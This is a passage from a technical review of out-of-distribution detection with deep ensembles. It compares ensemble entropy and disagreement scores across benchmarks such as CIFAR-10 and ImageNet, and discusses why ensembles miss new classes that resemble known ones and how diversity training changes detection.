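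The Laplace approximation, which estimates how uncertain a trained network's weights are and uses that estimate to sample predictions, scored within 0.2 points of the ensemble's disagreement on ImageNet in both groups. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than the plain single network, so its success may not carry over to other networks.

Of the methods in the benchmark, DDU is the most similar to the Mahalanobis score. It fits a Gaussian to each class in the feature space of a single network, trained with a constraint meant to keep distances between features meaningful. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.2 points behind the ensemble on near-OOD and 0.7 ahead on far-OOD. On ImageNet it trailed by 10.2 points on near-OOD and 2.2 on far-OOD. Hofman and colleagues recommend DDU when efficiency matters, which is reasonable for CIFAR-10 but poor advice for detecting new classes that resemble ImageNet's.

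If we count the credal wrapper as an ensemble with a better score, the ensemble's rank with ImageNet improves to joint second on near-OOD and first on far-OOD. With CIFAR-10, it improves to joint first on near-OOD and first on far-OOD. The only method ahead of it is credal relative likelihood, which scored 80.6% on ImageNet near-OOD. That method also trains ten networks but stops them at different points in training.

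## Does disagreement grow with distance from the training data?

The usual argument for ensembles on far-OOD inputs is that training pushes the members towards the same predictions on inputs like the training examples but leaves them free to differ on other inputs. For this to work, the differences must also appear in the class probabilities and be smaller on ID inputs. Disagreement should then be low on ID images, higher on near-OOD images and highest on far-OOD images.

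Xia and Bouganis point out that supporters of the idea that disagreement grows with distance from the training data tend to demonstrate it on toy data with few dimensions. In two dimensions, one can easily draw several curves that pass through the same points and fan out elsewhere. Image classifiers have thousands of input dimensions, and each step of the argument needs its own evidence in that setting.

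### Agreement where there are training examples

Statistical theory supports the first step under ideal conditions. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider models drawn from a Bayesian posterior, which weights each possible model by its prior plausibility and by how well it fits the training data. With a large number n of training examples, they prove that

disagreement ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / p(k)

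where p(k) is the true probability of class k for the input and σₖ²/n is the variance of the models' predictions for that class. Doubling the training data therefore halves the disagreement. Distance doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through σₖ², which is large when the prediction depends on weights that the training data leave poorly determined.

A similar approximation applies to any set of members whose predictions are close together. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive it by expanding the entropy around the average prediction q:

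disagreement ≈ ½ Σₖ Var[p(k)] / q(k)

With two classes, this is the variance divided by 2q(1 − q). If the members' probabilities have a variance of 0.01, disagreement is about 0.020 when the average is 0.5 and 0.056 when it is 0.9. The same variance produces more disagreement when the members are confident, which matters for the experiments below.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true class probabilities and that the data can determine the weights. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions look tenuous for deep networks. In practice, ensemble members also still disagree on some ID images. In the experiment by Xia and Bouganis, the average member misclassified 19.0% of ID test images and the ensemble misclassified 16.3%, so the average member must have chosen a different class from the ensemble on at least 2.7% of the images. A detector based on disagreement therefore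 has to distinguish OOD images from ID images on which the members also disagree.

### What the members share away from the data

The claim that nothing makes ensemble members agree away from the training data is weaker. The members share an architecture, a training procedure and a training set, and any of these can make them agree on an input unlike anything in that set.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, give a simple counterexample to the idea that disagreement grows with distance from the training data. Suppose a model can be only one of two functions, g and h, which give different outputs for every input. The data come from g and cover a limited region. Once enough observations rule out h, only g remains, so there is no disagreement on any input, however far it is from the data.

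Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so the outcome depends on which functions the architecture and the distribution of the weights favour before training. This is the prior over functions. For very wide networks with suitable random weights, it approaches a Gaussian process, which a kernel k(x, x′) describes by giving the covariance between the outputs at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at x₁, the variance that remains at x is

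variance(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / k(x₁, x₁)

One common choice is the RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²), where l is a length scale. Its variance is 0 at x₁, 0.63 at a distance of l and 0.98 at 2l, and approaches a maximum of 1. The argument for ensembles depends on this behaviour. But the kernel x·x′, for one-dimensional inputs, describes straight lines through the origin, so a single observation at any x₁ other than 0 fixes the slope and the variance is 0 at every distance.

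Most image classifiers in these benchmarks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. For a wide ReLU network, k(x, x) grows with the squared length of x, so the uncertainty at an input depends on its distance from zero as well as on the training data. D'Angelo and Henning also found no sign that the ReLU kernel measures the distance between two inputs. They conclude that we have no principled reason to expect uncertainty under this kernel to track the training distribution.

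They illustrated this with an infinitely wide ReLU network and 1,000 images of two handwritten digits. The points of lowest uncertainty weren't always digits, and the most uncertain test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain FashionMNIST picture of clothing. Comparing these two extremes shows that such reversals can happen, but not how often. On a two-dimensional problem, finite networks had much the same pattern of uncertainty as the infinite ones, so infinite width doesn't seem to be the cause.

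This work is about exact Bayesian inference, which a deep ensemble at best approximates. It removes a theoretical guarantee without proving that ensembles fail.

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can reduce disagreement. They fitted a periodic curve with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on test data, 0.014 against 0.029, though the margins of error overlap. Its uncertainty also stayed low well beyond the data, because it assumes that the pattern continues. Similarly, the built-in assumptions of convolutional networks about images help them classify new photographs of known classes, but could also lead all the ensemble members to treat an unknown object in the same way.

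Training the networks on the same data also affects how much they disagree, and Jain and Bates measured part of this effect. They trained groups of networks, giving each group a randomly reweighted copy of the training set and varying the random seeds within each group. Every example kept some influence, unlike in the resampling that made the original deep ensembles worse. This design separates disagreement due to random seeds from disagreement due to the sample of data.

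The data part was about 0.21 times as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10 and about 0.50 times as large on ImageNet. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seeds, had 0.94 times the disagreement of the seed part on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 times on ImageNet. It therefore captures most of the disagreement in the larger experiment. Jain and Bates offer this as an explanation for why ensembles succeed. They measured disagreement on the tasks the networks were trained on, so the data part could matter more on OOD images. Reweighting also can't reveal mistakes that every network of the same design makes, or mistakes caused by the absence of a whole class.

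### Confidence without limit in ReLU networks

Ensemble members can differ internally and still produce nearly the same softmax outputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1.

The proof rests on the fact that a ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. With finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them, where

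logit k at αx = α (rₖ · x) + cₖ

The vectors rₖ and constants cₖ are fixed within the region, so if no two classes have the same rₖ, the gap between the top logit and the others grows linearly with α for almost every x. For example, if there are two classes with equal constants and their values of rₖ · x differ by 1, the top probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends this to ensembles with a proof that, as a single feature grows without limit, MSP, ensemble entropy, disagreement and the variance of the members' probabilities all converge to fixed values. The proof requires that, in the region where the input ends up for each member, every logit depends on every feature.

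The fixed value of the disagreement need not be low. If each member becomes fully confident, its entropy falls to zero, and disagreement equals ensemble entropy. Five members that choose the same class have a disagreement of 0, while a four-to-one split gives 0.500 and a three-to-two split between two classes gives 0.673. An ensemble could detect such an input if its members chose different classes, but moving the input further away would no longer make it easier to detect.

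Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores can't detect OOD inputs reliably. The warning is fair, but the theorem doesn't establish how often the members choose the same class, and they leave open the effect of diversity. In their plots for a two-dimensional problem, an ordinary ensemble had large open-ended regions of constant uncertainty, while an ensemble trained to encourage differences among its members had less uniform regions. The plots used variance for the first ensemble and disagreement for the second, so the training method may not account for all of the difference.

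### Why SVHN and Textures are not that far

In both theorems, "far" means that input values grow without limit, but image pixels are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so two images of that size can be at most about 55 apart (the square root of 3,072). SVHN house numbers and resized Textures images lie in the same bounded space. They are far-OOD because of what they show and how they look, not because their pixel values are larger.

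The theorem can require much greater distances. Hein and colleagues multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN. Scaling by these factors takes most pixel values outside the permitted range.

Bounding the values doesn't prevent overconfidence, though. When they clipped the multiplied noise to the range from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. With a factor of 8, clipping sets about seven in eight noise values to the maximum, which leaves a mostly white picture with scattered darker and coloured specks, unlike the images in any far-OOD dataset in the standard groups.

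The same networks were less confident on ordinary OOD datasets. The table gives the average probability of the predicted class, in per cent, for one conventionally trained network on each ID dataset.

| Network trained on | ID test images | The other CIFAR set (near-OOD) | SVHN (far-OOD) | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1 | 56.0 | 57.0 | 61.4 |

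In these 2018 results, confidence fell on all the OOD images, but slightly less on SVHN, the far-OOD set, than on the near-OOD photographs. The networks therefore weren't completely confident on far-OOD images, but their confidence didn't fall steadily as the images became less like the training data.

### Entropy and disagreement from the same five networks

Xia and Bouganis compared the scores directly in 2022. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets. The near-OOD set, Near-ImageNet-200, contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the training classes. Caltech-45 contains photographs of other objects. The bottom row of the table shows the average result on the remaining datasets: Textures, ImageNet-O, random noise, colonoscopy frames and slides of bowel tissue. All figures are AUROCs in per cent, and the single-network column shows the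 average of the five members.

| OOD dataset | One network's entropy | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 | 78.2 | 79.7 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| Caltech-45 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| OpenImage-O | 86.2 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 83.5 |
| iNaturalist | 89.6 | 91.1 | 91.7 | 82.0 |
| Mean of the other five | 86.7 | 89.4 | 88.9 | 84.8 |

All four measures had better raw scores on iNaturalist than on the near-OOD set, which is consistent with the common summary. Ensemble entropy improved on a single network by 1.5 points on near-OOD, 1.4 on iNaturalist and 3.2 on Textures. The gain on random noise was 3.3 points, but this is weak evidence because single networks varied so much there.

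Disagreement scored below a single network on every dataset listed separately in the table. The gap was 0.2 points on near-OOD but 7.7 on iNaturalist, the opposite of what the argument implies. Random scores would give an FPR@95 of 95%. On iNaturalist, disagreement had an FPR@95 of 90.1%, compared with 59.2% for a single network.

Disagreement does tend to be higher on OOD images, so the argument isn't entirely wrong. An AUROC of 82.0% means that disagreement was higher on a random iNaturalist image than on a random ID image 82% of the time. But the AUROC of disagreement rose by only 4 points from the near-OOD set to iNaturalist, while the AUROC of a single network's entropy rose by more than 11.

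The main reason is that each member's prediction on the far-OOD images already has high entropy, so the entropy bound allows little disagreement. Two invented cases show how this can reverse a ranking.

| Input | Member A | Member B | Ensemble entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous ID image | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Unfamiliar plant | (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 1.386 | 0.106 |

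The ensemble members predict different classes for both images. Ensemble entropy ranks the plant as more likely to be OOD because the predictions for it are spread over all four classes, but disagreement ranks the ID image higher.

Xia and Bouganis also checked whether disagreement helps distinguish ID from OOD images once average entropy is known. In most cases, ID and OOD images with similar average entropy had much the same distribution of disagreement. Textures was an exception. Its images had slightly more disagreement than ID images of similar average entropy, and ensemble entropy, which includes disagreement, did better than average entropy. On iNaturalist, including disagreement lowered the score by 0.6 points compared with average entropy alone.

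Disagreement also varied much less than average entropy, so it had little effect on their sum. Average entropy alone produced most of the gain over a single network. An ensemble can therefore improve detection even when the score leaves out disagreement.

### When the members are overconfident

The exception was ImageNet-O, the set of images that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified, where disagreement did best. Xia and Bouganis suggest that their networks were also unusually confident on these images, so they could disagree more strongly. One network's confident mistake is easier to detect if another network confidently chooses a different class.

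The selection may exaggerate this advantage, because a random sample of difficult images might contain more mistakes that all members share. Still, the result links how well disagreement works to overconfidence more directly than to distance. ImageNet-O was a near-OOD dataset in the first version of OpenOOD, and disagreement was more useful there than on iNaturalist.

In *probly* (2026), disagreement beat the single ImageNet network on far-OOD detection, but that network was a weak baseline. Disagreement's AUROC on iNaturalist was 81.5%, almost the same as the 82.0% in 2022, so its advantage over the single network is weak evidence that disagreement has become a better detector.

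### Later tests in which disagreement does well

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained ensembles of five ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. They compared the usual entropy-based measure of disagreement with the variance and zero-one measures used in *probly*. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| OOD dataset | Disagreement | Variance | Zero-one |
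|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) | 86.0 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| Places365 (far-OOD) | 85.6 | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| SVHN (far-OOD) | 87.2 | 86.8 | 77.6 |

Disagreement had the highest raw score on all three datasets, but the comparison doesn't include entropy from one network or from the ensemble. It is therefore evidence about which measure of disagreement to use, and doesn't contradict the finding that entropy can be better. The scores also show no clear increase with distance, since the near-OOD score lies between the two far-OOD scores and all three are within 1.6 points of each other. Hofman and colleagues warn that the kind of shift, including whether it is near-OOD or far-OOD, can affect which measure works best.

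Disagreement probably works better in the CIFAR-10 setting than with 200 ImageNet classes. One possible reason is that members that stay fairly confident on OOD images have more room to contradict each other, and CIFAR-10 networks may stay more confident. In tests by Hein and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network gave its predicted class an average probability of 80.0% on SVHN, whereas a CIFAR-100 network gave 57.0%. These figures come from different networks, so they support the explanation but don't settle it.

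Toure and Stephens compared disagreement with MSP, a confidence score. They trained a network to predict whether intensive-care patients would die, using 44 measurements per patient, and treated newborns as OOD. Disagreement had an AUROC of 80.2%, compared with 68.8% for MSP. Entropy of the same probabilities would have ranked the patients exactly as MSP did, because there are only two classes.

The 80.2% comes from a Bayesian neural network, not a deep ensemble. The network learns a distribution over its weights, and Toure and Stephens drew 512 sets of weights from it. A deep ensemble's disagreement scored 75.2% on the same task. The 68.8% MSP baseline also comes from the Bayesian network, so the difference between 75.2% and 68.8% doesn't measure how much the ensemble improved on one of its own members.

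The test also differs from image benchmarks, where OOD usually means a new class. Newborns either survive or die, like the patients in the training data, so both known classes still apply. The kind of patient changes, which makes this covariate shift. A detector that does well here may be useful in a hospital, but the result doesn't show that it can recognise a new class.

Ambiguity among the ID patients may explain why disagreement did so much better than MSP. Medical outcomes are often uncertain even for familiar patients, whereas most ID photographs have a fairly clear label. Suppose all the members give an ordinary patient a 40% risk of death. MSP is then 0.6 and disagreement is zero. For a newborn, one member predicts a 5% risk and another 45%. The average is 25%, so MSP is 0.75, but disagreement is 0.119. The ordinary patient has the lower MSP and so looks more likely to be OOD, while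 disagreement correctly singles out the newborn.

Toure and Stephens found a smaller advantage for disagreement on images. Disagreement scored 72.4% and MSP 66.5% when a network trained on FashionMNIST clothes was tested on handwritten Japanese characters. Ambiguity could matter here too, since shirts, pullovers and coats look alike in small greyscale images. The network was again Bayesian, with two hidden layers and no convolutions, so it is very different from an ensemble of five ResNet-50s.

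The intensive-care test also shows that a larger increase in average disagreement does not always mean better detection. The variance of the predicted probabilities was on average 1.71 times as high for newborns as for ID patients, and entropy-based disagreement was 1.61 times as high, but variance had the lower AUROC (77.8% against 80.2%). A few very high scores can raise the average for newborns even when most of their scores overlap with those of ID patients.

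## Why ensembles miss new classes that resemble known ones

Suppose a classifier of animal photographs has classes for wolves, huskies and deer, but none for coyotes. In its training images, animals with a grey-brown coat, upright ears and a lowered tail are usually labelled "wolf". A coyote has all three features. Five ensemble members trained from different seeds have learned much the same features, so each predicts "wolf" for a coyote with high probability.

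| Photograph | Each member's prediction (wolf, husky, deer) | Ensemble entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wolf in good light | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.154 | 0 |
| A husky in deep snow | (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 0.742 | 0 |
| A coyote | (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 0.154 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, and for simplicity all five members give the same prediction for each photograph. The coyote gets the same scores as an ordinary wolf, so neither ensemble entropy nor disagreement can detect that it belongs to a new class. The husky has higher ensemble entropy than the coyote, so it looks more likely to be from a new class, even though husky is a known class.

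At least three things could cause this failure, and each would show up in a different experiment.

| Explanation | In the example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | No member computes anything that differs between wolves and coyotes | A simple classifier trained on the members' features, with labelled examples of both animals, still can't separate them |
| Ambiguous known images | The husky has as much entropy as many coyotes, or more | Detection improves a lot when the test leaves out ambiguous ID images |
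| A different question | The features do differ, but the score reflects only how clearly "wolf" beats "husky" and "deer" | A score that compares known with unknown classes finds the coyote using the same features |

All three can be true at once, and the published experiments suggest that they often are.

### Features that the labels don't reward

Coyotes have larger ears relative to their heads than wolves do. If ear size doesn't help separate wolves from huskies or deer, learning to measure it doesn't lower the training loss. This holds for every member of the ensemble, because changing the random seed doesn't change the labels. Some members may still learn ear size by chance, which is one way an ensemble could detect coyotes better than a single network.

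Shared blind spots limit what more members can achieve. If a share s of the OOD images get the same scores as ordinary ID images from every member, those images win only half of their comparisons, and so

AUROC ≤ 1 − s/2

With s = 0.3, the ensemble can't exceed 85%, whether it has five members or five hundred.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a case similar to the coyote one. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The network can separate cats from vehicles without learning anything that separates cats from dogs, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

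When the Mahalanobis score detects OOD images poorly, the features might still contain the information needed, and the score might just use them badly. To check this on ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ID and OOD images together and told it which were which, information no real detector has. This "oracle" still couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the dataset of new classes in a familiar style. Even with features from ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points short of perfect.

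Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call that shortfall irreducible, because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images, and a detector could combine the features of all five ensemble members. The experiment does show that some new classes are hard to detect from one network's features, even when the classifier is trained with the correct labels.

### Ambiguous images of known classes

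Ambiguity also makes detection harder by raising the scores of ID images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so even an excellent classifier should have low confidence in any single label. Li and colleagues compared images that human annotators had given more than one label with ImageNet-OOD. Scores based on the logits or probabilities separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%.

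The effect of ambiguous ID images on the overall AUROC depends on how common they are. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the ID test images had an AUROC of 60% and the rest had 85%, the overall AUROC would be 80%, and removing the ambiguous images would raise it by 5 points. Ambiguity can therefore lower the AUROC by several points without being the main problem.

Scoring by disagreement removes the false alarm on the husky, which scores zero and is accepted as in-distribution. The coyote also scores zero, so the ensemble still misses it.

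Ambiguous ID images also affect far-OOD detection, because both tests use the same ID images. They do more harm in near-OOD detection if the new classes produce only moderate entropy, since far-OOD images with very diffuse predictions can have higher entropy than even an ambiguous husky image.

### Which known class, or any known class?

The broadest of the three explanations, which Li and colleagues put in their title, is that detection scores measure the wrong thing. A softmax score measures uncertainty about which known class an image belongs to, and a feature distance measures how unusual its features are. Neither measures whether the image belongs to any known class. If Li and colleagues are right, the network already contains some of the information needed to detect coyotes, but the score doesn't use it.

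Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) provide good evidence for this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they tested CLIP without further training. With only the names of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images (near-OOD) was 69.5%. When they added the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how much probability went to the original 100, the AUROC rose to 94.7%. On SVHN house numbers (far-OOD), adding the word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%.

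Both versions used the same image features, so missing features can't explain the 25-point difference on near-OOD. CLIP could tell the classes apart once the new ones were among the options. But adding a coyote class requires knowing in advance that coyotes will appear, so the result identifies the problem without providing a detector for unforeseen classes.

Li and colleagues found something similar with the Mahalanobis score. Restricting it to the feature directions that best distinguished a particular OOD dataset from in-distribution data raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. With one of the networks, though, the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so nobody could choose the best directions without knowing the OOD data in advance.

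Training an extra "none of these" class is an obvious fix, but it works least well for new classes that resemble known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network with two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly classified bottles and cans, which are like cups, as unknown, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

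They also argue that better estimates of epistemic uncertainty can't help. With unlimited ID data, every plausible model would make the same predictions, so disagreement between models couldn't reveal inputs from a new class, such as coyotes. In a small experiment, they fitted a Bayesian last layer to fixed ResNet-18 features for three classes. As the training data grew, detection performance fell towards that of a single set of weights.

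This argument is weak because lower disagreement doesn't necessarily make detection worse. If disagreement halves on every input, as it does in Jain and Bates's approximation when the data double, the ranking of the images doesn't change, and neither does AUROC. The ranking by ensemble entropy is more likely to change, because the members' average entropy doesn't shrink in the same way and becomes a larger part of the total. The experiment also varied only the last layer, whereas the members of a deep ensemble learn their own features, so it doesn't measure what happens to a deep ensemble as its training set grows. It is still a reason to be cautious about relying on disagreement.

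### Training members to disagree on unlabelled images

If ensemble members miss coyotes because training doesn't reward them for distinguishing coyotes from the known classes, then adding such a reward should help. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) adds one using a batch of unlabelled images that includes some from the new classes.

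Suppose a wildlife camera has taken unlabelled photographs of wolves and coyotes. Two ensemble members continue training on the original labelled data plus this batch, with every photograph in the batch labelled "deer" for one member and "husky" for the other. The wolves' false labels conflict with the many correctly labelled wolves in the training set, but the coyotes' false labels have no such conflict. Networks tend to fit contradictory labels late in training, so stopping early should leave both members predicting "wolf" for the wolves, while one predicts "deer" and the other "husky" for the coyotes. To do that, each member has to learn some difference between the two animals.

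Țifrea and colleagues use accuracy on held-out ID images to choose the stopping point. They then score an image by the average total variation distance between pairs of members, ½ Σₖ |pᵢ(k) − pⱼ(k)|. This distance is 0 when two members give identical predictions and 1 when they put all their probability on different classes.

The table gives AUROC in per cent. The ordinary ensemble has five members and uses ensemble entropy, and the ensemble trained to disagree has three. The last column shows a single classifier trained to separate the labelled images from the unlabelled batch.

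| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary ensemble | Trained to disagree | Labelled vs unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (far) | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (far) | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (far) | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Five SVHN digits | The other five (near) | 92 | 95 | 81 |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes | The other five (near) | 80 | 89 | 85 |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | The other 50 (near) | 78 | 81 | 66 |

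The split of CIFAR-10 is a good test of detecting new classes that resemble known ones, because the known half includes cats, deer and automobiles and the unknown half includes dogs, horses and trucks. Training the ensemble's members to disagree gained 9 points on this split. The average gain over the ordinary ensemble was 5 points on near-OOD and nearly 9 on far-OOD, where the raw scores were close to perfect.

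These gains fit the missing-features explanation, since ordinary small networks detected the new classes better once training rewarded it. The comparison with an ordinary ensemble isn't fair, though, because half of the unlabelled batch came from the classes used in the test, which gave these members information that ordinary ones lacked. The method might suit a hospital that reviews its scans weekly, but not a detector that has to recognise the first coyote it encounters.

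The last column bears on the idea that the scores measure the wrong thing. Its classifier comes closest to directly predicting whether an image is known, yet it did worse than the ordinary ensemble on two of the three near-OOD tests. Half of its "unknown" training examples were really ID images, which makes the task harder when known and unknown classes look alike. Training a classifier to predict whether an image is known isn't enough if the training labels are poor.

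How the members' predictions are combined also matters. In a five-member version trained on CIFAR-100, the pairwise distance detected SVHN perfectly, but ensemble entropy had an AUROC of 36%, worse than chance. One likely reason is that when five members each put all their probability on a different class, the entropy is only ln 5, or 1.61, and ID predictions spread over many of the 100 classes can exceed that. For ordinary ensembles, entropy was slightly better than the pairwise distance, averaging 87% against 86% over the six tests, presumably because their members' predictions rarely contradicted each other.

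### Disagreement on hard training images

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid the need for OOD images by making members disagree on difficult images from the training set. For a random pair of members, they take the class ŷ that one of them predicts and add a penalty

−ln[ pₘ(ŷ)(1 − pₗ(ŷ)) + pₗ(ŷ)(1 − pₘ(ŷ)) ]

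The penalty is 2.84 if both members give "wolf" a probability of 0.97, but only 0.08 if one gives it 0.97 and the other 0.05. The penalty counts more for images that the ensemble currently classifies badly, so it pushes members harder to differ on a confusing husky than on a clear wolf.

An image's score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability that any member gives to each class. The score is 1 when all the members make the same prediction and 5 when five members are certain of five different classes. A coyote that all five members confidently call a wolf would score 1, the lowest possible value.

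The table shows AUROC in per cent for ImageNet as the ID data. Both OOD datasets are far-OOD in OpenOOD v1.5.

| Method | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|
| One network, MSP | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary ensemble, MSP | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| Members with varied training settings, MSP | 96.9 | 92.3 |
| Trained to disagree, MSP | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| Trained to disagree, sum of highest probabilities | 97.7 | 94.1 |

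The best version's two AUROCs were 1.9 and 3.0 points higher than the ordinary ensemble's, but most of that gain required both the new score and the new training. The ensemble's accuracy on ImageNet also fell from 85.5% to 82.9%. Another table in the same paper lists an accuracy of 85.3% beside the same two AUROCs, so the size of the drop is unclear.

When Rubinstein and colleagues compared several scores on a diversified ensemble, disagreement (mutual information) had an AUROC of 58.6% on iNaturalist, against 96.0% for ensemble entropy. The low figure is puzzling because they also report that the best detector's members predicted an average of 4.68 different classes per iNaturalist image, compared with 1.36 per ID image. Such varied predictions would normally produce a high disagreement score. The two results may come from differently trained ensembles, but until someone explains the discrepancy,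 the 58.6% is weak evidence against using disagreement for detection.

This work is less informative about the coyote problem than it first seems, because it has no near-OOD results under the version 1.5 grouping. All five ensemble members also share one frozen network except for its last two layers, so they can combine its features differently but can't learn many new ones.

### Members that look at different parts of the image

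In *Diversifying Deep Ensembles*, Dereka, Karpukhin and colleagues (2023) more directly encourage ensemble members to use different features. During training they compute a saliency map for each member, which marks the parts of the image that most affect its prediction, and penalise members whose maps are similar. If one member relies on a wolf's coat and another on its ears, a coyote's larger ears might change at least one prediction.

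Their five-member ensembles on the OpenOOD groups had these AUROCs, near-OOD first and far-OOD second.

| ID data | Ordinary ensemble | Different saliency maps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.5 / 98.3 | 96.6 / 99.9 | 4.1 / 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.1 / 93.6 | 92.1 / 94.6 | 1.0 / 1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.6 / 80.6 | 83.7 / 82.4 | 1.1 / 1.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | 75.0 / 82.7 | 75.3 / 86.0 | 0.2 / 3.3 |

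Near-OOD detection improved on all four datasets, but barely on ImageNet. The saliency maps may not account for all of the improvement, because Dereka and colleagues also introduce a new score, the largest of the members' averaged logits. If they used it for the new ensemble and averaged probabilities for the ordinary one, the score could explain part of the gain. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results, switching a single network from MSP to maximum logit raised AUROC by 0.8 points on near-OOD and 1.9 on far-OOD with CIFAR-100, and by 0.5 and 4.4 with ImageNet. Those gains are very close to the ones in the table. With CIFAR-10, the switch lowered near-OOD AUROC, so the saliency maps seem more useful there.

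The members' predictions also hardly became more varied. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of different errors to shared errors was 0.86 both with and without the penalty. ADP, another method in the comparison, directly encourages members to make different predictions. It roughly doubled the ratio to 1.78, but improved detection by only 0.4 points on near-OOD and 0.8 on far-OOD.

The ImageNet test is weak for a different reason. Its ensemble members must have been nearly identical, because averaging five ordinary ones lowered the classification error by only 0.6 points, from 25.4% to 24.8%, while Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gained three points with five.

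### More diversity or better features

In *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, Gillis and colleagues (2026) put 32 output layers on one frozen network trained on five CIFAR-10 classes. They used the other five classes as near-OOD data and SVHN as far-OOD data, and averaged the results over ten runs. These aren't full deep ensembles, because the members share nearly everything, but they allow a cleaner comparison because the features stay fixed while the diversity of the output layers changes.

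With a small convolutional network, disagreement among the output layers detected near-OOD inputs with an AUROC of 64.6%. Forcing the layers to have different weights raised it to 65.6%. Using a more accurate network instead raised it to 74.6%. On far-OOD inputs, forcing different weights lowered AUROC by 1.2 points, and the more accurate network raised it by nearly 15.

Gillis and colleagues then made the outputs of the layers less correlated. On a ResNet-18, this scored 1.5 points higher on near-OOD and 2.0 points higher on far-OOD than forcing the weights apart. On a stronger network, it added 2.4 points on far-OOD, but the 0.3-point gain on near-OOD was within the noise. Output layers can't make different predictions based on ear size if the features they receive don't include it.

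Fort and colleagues tested how much near-OOD detection can improve with better features, using single networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, with CIFAR-10 as the near-OOD dataset.

| Pre-trained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, a ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| BiT, a larger ResNet | 91.6 | 83.7 | 90.1 |
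| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 90.2 | 95.3 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| ResNet and transformer hybrid | 91.7 | 92.1 | 96.2 |

In 2021, the hybrid scored 96.2% on this test with a single network, up from a previous best of about 85%. It also scored 99.0% on Textures, 97.8% on SVHN and 94.0% on Places365. By raw score, Places365 was harder than CIFAR-10, even though it is in OpenOOD's far-OOD group.

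Pre-training data alone doesn't explain the improvement. The smaller ResNet had the same pre-training data and stayed near 82%.

The labels used in pre-training also matter. Fort and colleagues compared transformers pre-trained with and without labels, stopping the one with labels early so that both reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis score was 93.1% with labels and 88.8% without. The missing-features explanation predicts this difference, because training on labels for thousands of classes rewards distinctions that training on 100 classes doesn't.

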